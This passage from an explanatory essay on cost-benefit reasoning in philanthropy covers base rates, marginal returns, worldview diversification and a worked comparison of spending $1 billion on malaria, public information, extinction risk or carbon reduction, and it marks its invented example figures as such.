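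Remedies are also hard to compare. Some of Alexander's readers wanted platforms to be legally responsible for whatever their algorithms promote, as a newspaper is for what it prints. Others replied that recommendations help billions of people find things they enjoy, and that such a law would close useful services. By Alexander's standards, the law could be worth considering if someone showed that its benefits exceeded those losses. Adding a sentence of context to the *Tribune* headline would have restricted nobody, but suppressing accurate stories about vaccine deaths would have to meet his much higher standard for censorship, even though such stories did far more damage than the false ones.

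### Correcting the sum

The headline left out the base rate, which is how often something happens in the whole population. If 0.7% of people in their fifties die in an ordinary year, and a million of them get a vaccine, about 270 will die within two weeks by chance alone. Investigators should ask whether more than 270 died, which they can't learn from a single death.

Base rates also explain why a rare event can seem constant. One of Alexander's readers estimated that an American school would have a shooting about once every 3,000 years. With roughly 130,000 schools, that is about 43 shootings a year, enough for the national news to report one most weeks. Another reader objected that such counts usually include fights and accidents, while attacks in which someone tries to kill random strangers happen only a few times a year. At four a year, the average wait at any one school would be more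 than 30,000 years. Both figures can be correct because they define a shooting differently, so an analyst has to use the same definition when counting deaths and when evaluating a policy meant to prevent them.

For harms that are already happening, then, the cost-benefit calculation should start with mortality data rather than headlines, search traffic or surveys of what worries people. Those other sources are useful for finding out which facts the public lacks.

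Many warnings can be misleading too, because they may all come from one source. Suppose an analyst gives a new danger a 1% chance of being real, and thinks a worried article is twice as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. After ten articles by reporters who investigated separately, she should raise her estimate to about 91%. If all ten repeat the same press release, they count as one article, and she should raise it only to about 2%. One of Alexander's readers similarly warned against treating each person frightened about climate change as fresh evidence.

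The reverse error is to dismiss warnings because there are so many or because they conflict. In Pargin's novel, Ether compares the internet to having one neighbour who fears a drought and another who fears a flood, and says somebody has to be wrong. Abbott answers that this wouldn't make them both wrong. A reader in central Europe added that both neighbours could be right, because rain there now tends to come in violent bursts with dry weeks between.

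Mortality data leave out dangers that have not struck yet, so a table of deaths for 2018 would have shown none from Covid. For such dangers the analyst has to rely on models and expert estimates, but she can still limit the influence of news coverage. She can write down the evidence for each probability and ask whether the figure would be lower if the danger had been in the news half as often. If it would, and only the coverage supports the higher figure, she should use the lower one.

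## How to divide attention under uncertainty, with a worked example

An analyst who has kept news coverage from inflating her estimates still has to decide how much to give each problem. Coefficient Giving, which directs money for the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made this kind of decision in July 2026. It raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, and *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains why. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that looks for the cheapest ways to save and improve lives, mostly in poor countries.

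### The next dollar

Coefficient Giving tries to make the next dollar do equal good wherever it goes. To do this, it sets a "funding bar", the minimum good a dollar must do to qualify for a grant. It halved its bar for global health because it expects to have much more money in future. A health grant now qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for every $100 spent, up from $50.

GiveWell, which uses a different scale, had lowered its own bar from 8 to 6. Coefficient Giving's new bar is about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, so GiveWell was still turning down grants that were better than the weakest ones Coefficient Giving would accept. Moving money to GiveWell would fund those better grants and bring the two bars closer together.

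The next dollar often does less good than the average one, as with the third metre of the town's flood barrier. In an example from GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025), mosquito nets save a life for every $5,000 spent where malaria is worst, but a donor who gives after those places are covered saves one for every $8,000.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

For many problems nobody has measured what the next dollar does. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that gives career advice, breaks the question into three parts. Scale is the good done by solving the problem, tractability (which 80,000 Hours calls solvability) is how much of it extra resources would solve, and neglectedness depends on how little others already spend. Multiplied together, they give the good done per dollar, because the middle terms cancel:

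(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Suppose a disease kills one million people a year, the world spends $1 billion a year on it, and doubling that spending would prevent 10% of the deaths. At that rate, a 1% increase in spending would cost $10 million and prevent 0.1% of the deaths, or 1,000, so each life saved would cost $10,000. If the world already spent $10 billion a year and doubling it would still prevent only 10% of the deaths, each life saved would cost $100,000.

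80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. By its 2016 scores, working on risks from AI was over 1,000 times as promising as working on health in poor countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. This comparison requires deciding how many years of healthy life are worth as much as a small cut in the risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations and calls its exchange rates extremely uncertain.

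The framework is good for finding problems that deserve a closer look. It adds little for malaria, since anyone who knows how many deaths a doubled budget would prevent can already work out the cost per life saved.

### Paying to find out

Sometimes the best use of money is to research how to spend the rest. GiveWell (2026) describes a study it is funding in Burkina Faso, where health workers give young children the first of three daily doses of malaria medicine and leave the other two with their caregivers. Surveyors ask the caregivers whether the children took them, but some may misremember or feel pressure to say yes, so researchers will test the children's blood. If many children are missing doses that matter, GiveWell will lower its estimate of the programme's benefits and may consider having health workers watch the children take all three.

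The value of information is how much it improves a decision on average. Suppose a fund can choose between a programme that is certain to save 200,000 lives and a new one that has a 25% chance of saving 400,000 and otherwise saves nobody. Without more information, it should choose the first, because the second saves only 100,000 on average. If a study could show in advance whether the new programme works, the fund would save 400,000 lives a quarter of the time and 200,000 otherwise, an average of 250,000. If lives saved are proportional to spending, the fund could spend up to $200 million of a $1 billion budget on the study before the cost cancelled out the gain. If the new programme could save at most 150,000 people, the study would be worth nothing, because no result would change the decision.

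### Several worldviews, or one safe choice

A funder can't learn from any study how much an animal's suffering matters, or how much a life in 2500 does. Coefficient Giving responds by dividing its money among four worldviews, as it describes in *Worldview Diversification*, with priority on global health, preventing catastrophes, scientific progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. In 2026 it was expanding its work on AI and biosecurity as well as on global health.

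The simplest objection to splitting the money is that it does less good on average. Suppose a fund is 60% confident in one worldview and 40% in another, and its whole budget would save 200,000 lives, or do equal good, if spent on the right one and none if spent on the other. Putting everything on the first achieves 120,000 on average, while an even split achieves 100,000 for certain. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* shows that in such a case someone who maximises expected value should put everything into one cause, while someone who wants to limit the worst outcome should split the money equally. Coefficient Giving itself points out that a philanthropist has less reason to hedge than an investor, who might go bankrupt.

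In *Worldview Diversification*, an earlier essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Karnofsky (2016) imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich. They would probably agree that whoever ended up with the money should share it among their causes, but somebody still has to choose the shares. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objected that if the supporters of each worldview negotiate, the result depends partly on who is most stubborn.

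The strongest reason to split a large budget is that each cause runs out of its best projects. This is the equal-returns rule again, and it applies even if the worldviews can be compared.

Another response to uncertainty is robust choice, which means looking for an option that does acceptably under many assumptions, even if it is not the best under any of them. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025) applies a version of this to politics. The fund supports climate work in the United States, Europe and Asia, and among conservatives as well as progressives, because a political defeat in one place need not mean a defeat in another. If two programmes each have a 50% chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance that both fail is 25%. Splitting the money between them doesn't raise the expected benefit, but it makes a total loss less likely.

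### A billion dollars, four ways

Suppose a fund has $1 billion and four options.

GiveWell's recent grants for malaria prevention have saved lives at an average cost of about $5,500 each with nets and $4,000 each with medicine. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a joint $276 million grant with GiveWell for about 90 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at a cost of roughly $4,100 per death prevented. At a rounded cost of $5,000 per life, a billion dollars saves 200,000 lives.

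If cutting carbon dioxide costs $50 a ton, the same money would cut 20 million tons. At Bressler's rate of one death per 4,434 tons, that would prevent about 4,500 deaths by 2100, not counting other benefits.

For a danger that would kill everyone, it is easier to begin with what the money would have to achieve. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion. To match malaria prevention, the fund has to lower the probability of extinction by:

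200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.000024, or about 0.0024 percentage points

That is about one chance in 41,000. It stays at 0.0024 percentage points with the UN projection of 8.3 billion people reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). To estimate what the money would achieve, the fund could start with Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption that $400 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. At that rate, a billion dollars lowers the risk by 0.00025 percentage points and saves 20,500 lives on average. This estimate could be too high because their catastrophes might leave three billion survivors, but it could also be too low because the first billion dollars would probably go to the best projects.

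Better public information saves lives only indirectly, so the fund has to value it through something it changes, such as vaccination. GiveWell estimates that New Incentives, a charity that pays caregivers in Nigeria to bring infants for vaccination, spends $146 for each extra infant vaccinated and $4,500 for each life saved. About 31 extra vaccinations therefore save one life. In places with similar death rates, an information campaign would be as cost-effective as malaria prevention if it cost about $162 per extra vaccination. If a campaign reached 100 million parents at $10 each, and 2% of them vaccinated an infant who would otherwise have gone without, two million more infants would be vaccinated and about 65,000 lives saved.

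| Use of $1 billion | Starting assumption | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria prevention | $5,000 per life | 200,000 |
| Public information | $500 per extra vaccination | 65,000 |
| Preventing extinction | 0.00025 points off the risk | 20,500 |
| Cutting carbon | $50 a ton, 4,434 tons per death | 4,500 |

The malaria figure has by far the best evidence behind it. The 2% for public information is invented, and the extinction figure depends on Shulman and Thornley's judgement.

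### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one assumption in each row and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed assumption | Lives saved by that option | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria prevention costs $8,000 per life | 125,000 | None |
| Carbon costs $21 a ton | 10,700 | None |
| Carbon costs $1 a ton | 225,500 | Carbon passes malaria |
| Emissions are lower, at 9,318 tons per death | 2,100 | None |
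| Spending lowers extinction risk five times as much | 102,500 | Extinction passes information, not malaria |
| Spending lowers extinction risk ten times as much | 205,000 | Extinction just passes malaria |
| Spending does not lower extinction risk | 0 | Extinction falls to last |
| 30 billion future people count fully | 95,500 | Extinction passes information, not malaria |
| 10¹⁶ future people count for 1/100,000 each | 270,500 | Extinction passes malaria |
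| Information costs $150 per extra vaccination | 216,000 | Information passes malaria |

The average carbon price is now nearly $21 a ton, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). Companies have a reason to make any cut that costs less than the price, so the price is a rough guide to the cost of the next cut. Cheaper cuts probably remain elsewhere, since most carbon markets charge less than $10 a ton and 71% of emissions have no price at all, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. But to match malaria prevention, cuts would have to cost no more than about $1.13 a ton, the same as for vaccines, and only 54 cents on Bressler's lower emissions path.

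The emissions path matters less. In late 2025, ProPublica and the Guardian used Bressler's method to estimate the deaths from an extra 5.7 billion tons of emissions that they attributed to President Trump's policies. They got 1.3 million on the high path and 613,000 on the low one. That twofold difference is nearly 700,000 deaths, but even on the high path, malaria prevention saves 44 times as many lives per dollar as cutting carbon at $50 a ton.

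The carbon figure also leaves out many of the benefits of cutting emissions. Baldassare, Lute and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions*, estimated that 3,084 companies could prevent over 4.4 million deaths by 2100 if they kept their climate pledges. They treated this as a lower bound because, like Bressler, they left out storms, droughts, rising seas, conflict and dirty air. UT Austin's *UT Global Study Shows Climate Action Could Prevent 13 Million Deaths Worldwide* (2026) reports research finding that limiting warming to 2°C would prevent more than 13.5 million deaths from air pollution between 2020 and 2050. But even if these other benefits saved ten times as many people as the milder temperatures, the fund's 20 million tons would save only about 50,000 people.

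Climate spending is most likely to match malaria prevention if it funds political campaigns. Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 5% chance of winning a law that avoids 400 million tons of emissions. On average it avoids 20 million tons, at 50 cents each, which is slightly better than malaria prevention even on the low path. Founders Pledge funds climate advocacy because philanthropy is only about 1/200th of climate spending and may do the most good by influencing the rest. But a campaign for more health aid could have the same advantage, so a fair comparison would include one.

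The case for spending a billion dollars on preventing extinction depends on how much of the risk the money can remove. To match malaria prevention, the fund would have to remove one part in 4,100 of the risk this century if that risk is 10%, or one part in 410 if it is 1%. A well-chosen project might achieve either reduction.

The weight given to future people can matter more than everything else in the table, but only if there will be a great many of them. The table's 30 billion comes from the low birth-rate projection that Thorstad cites, and even at full weight they don't put extinction ahead of malaria. If anything, that row overstates the case for working on extinction, because it leaves out the descendants of the children whom nets save. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people, giving each a hundred-thousandth of the weight of a person alive today is enough to reverse the order. Carbon gains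 less from weight on future people, since Bressler already counts a death in 2100 as much as one today. He estimates that a million extra tons emitted in 2020 cause five deaths between 2046 and 2050 and 40 between 2096 and 2100.

### Dividing the money

The cost of saving a life rises as the fund uses up each option's best projects, so malaria should not necessarily get the whole billion. The invented costs below show how the fund might divide the money.

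| Option | Cost per life at first | Cost per life after that |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria prevention | $5,000 for $400m, then $8,000 for $400m | $16,000 |
| Preventing extinction | $4,000 for $100m | $50,000 |
| Public information | $6,000 for $100m | $15,000 |
| Cutting carbon | $220,000 | $220,000 |

Spending everything on malaria saves 142,500 lives. Spending $800 million on malaria and $100 million each on extinction and public information saves about 172,000.

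The split is also fairly robust. If the money for preventing extinction achieves nothing, the fund still saves about 147,000 people, more than it would by spending everything on malaria. If the information campaign fails too, the fund saves 130,000, which is 12,500 fewer than under the malaria-only plan. A fund that gives some weight to future people might accept that risk. Carbon reduction gets no money in this split, but a campaign that avoided emissions at 50 cents a ton would get a share.

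### From money to attention

An hour of attention is worth the chance that it changes a decision, multiplied by the difference that change makes. If someone earns $25 an hour and gives it all to malaria prevention, 200 hours of work save a life, which is a useful benchmark for other ways of spending the time.

Research can do much more good when a large budget depends on it. GiveWell's 15 malaria researchers spend more than 20,000 hours a year on their work. If they make $1 billion of malaria spending 1% more effective, they save 2,000 extra lives, or about one for every ten hours of research. Another 20,000 hours would probably achieve less, because the team is likely to answer the most important questions first.

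The value of news coverage depends heavily on timing. Suppose 100,000 people each spend ten minutes reading the newspaper editor's investigation, about 16,700 hours in all, and the coverage has a 2% chance of persuading ministers to move $10 million from sea walls that would save 100 people to vaccines that would save 2,000. That would save 38 more lives on average, or one for every 440 hours of reading. If she publishes just before the budget vote and raises the chance to 20%, the average is one life for every 44 hours. If she publishes the day after the vote, the investigation may achieve nothing until the next budget.

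A vote can be worth many hours of reading, but only when the result is in doubt and the parties differ. Suppose a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, and one party would spend an extra $1 billion on malaria. Her vote for that party would save 0.2 lives on average. If she needs five hours of reading to decide to cast it rather than stay at home, such reading saves one life per 25 hours on average. If both parties promise the same aid, her reading does nothing for malaria, though it may still help her choose on other grounds.

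Personal worry saves people only if it leads to a decision, such as getting a vaccine, giving money or joining a campaign, and it makes the worried person less happy. Once they have done what they can, more worry doesn't help. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* warns that people tend to take up whichever issue first gets their attention, usually one that everyone is already discussing. The editor can avoid this mistake by asking, for each of her three stories, who still has a decision to make and when they will make it.

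### How the calculation goes wrong

The most common mistake is to rank problems by total harm instead of marginal benefit. According to figures cited by 80,000 Hours, cancer causes 8% of the world's ill-health and malaria 2.7%, but that doesn't show that the next dollar should go to cancer. An analyst can check for this mistake by asking whether her ranking would change if another donor had just given the top problem $10 billion. If it wouldn't, she has probably ranked the problems by size. Other donors' plans also affect what a small gift achieves. If GiveWell had planned to fund a vitamin programme fully, a $50 gift to that programme frees $50 of GiveWell's money, which may go to mosquito nets.

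If a tiny change in one number reverses a ranking, the ranking is more precise than the evidence supports. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants for the same malaria medicine programme, one in Nigeria at about $3,500 per life saved and one in Togo at $6,500. It rounds its averages up to the nearest $500 because its models are too imprecise to support finer distinctions, so a donor should treat charities that cost $4,000 and $4,100 per life saved as equal.

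Double counting can produce an estimate of lives saved that exceeds the number of deaths there were to prevent. Suppose malaria would kill 1,000 children in a district, and nets alone would prevent half of those deaths, as would medicine alone. If the two work independently, together they save 750 children, not the 1,000 you get by adding their separate effects. A subtler version is to count all the deaths from heart disease but only the money spent on one rare form of it, which makes the problem look far more neglected than it is.

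Leaving out an option is harder to notice, because every number in the table may be correct. In the air pollution research, for example, poorer countries that leave more of the emissions cuts to richer ones lose some of the cleaner air that those cuts would have brought. The researchers therefore added an option in which poorer countries spend the money they save on ordinary pollution controls, and it did best overall. Similarly, the fund's table has no row for radio campaigns about children's health. In *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*, an online discussion, one commenter puts the cost per life saved at roughly $600 for Development Media International, a charity that runs such campaigns. The figure is informal, and the charity could hardly spend a billion dollars at that cost per life, but it is low enough to deserve a proper study.

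### Whether multiplying guesses helps

A sceptic could accept all these corrections and still object that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks like knowledge. If an analyst multiplies three guesses, each typically three times too high or too low, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about seven, provided the errors are independent and so partly cancel. If she overestimates all three by that much, the result will be 27 times too high. GiveWell (2017) gives the limits of its own estimates as a reason to also consider other factors, such as the strength of the evidence and an organisation's record.

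The best reply is that a break-even figure requires fewer guesses. The fund can calculate that its spending on preventing extinction must lower the risk by 0.0024 percentage points to break even, using only the cost of saving a life from malaria and the number of people alive, both of which it knows fairly well. It doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 10%. The test is decisive against carbon at $50 a ton, because the benefits would have to be 44 times larger than Bressler's central estimate to break even.

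The test cannot settle the question for extinction because plausible guesses about what a billion dollars would achieve fall both above and below 0.0024 points. It also doesn't determine how much future people should count. If there will be 10¹⁶ of them and the starting estimate is right, malaria prevention remains the better choice only if each counts for less than about 1/140,000 of a person alive today.
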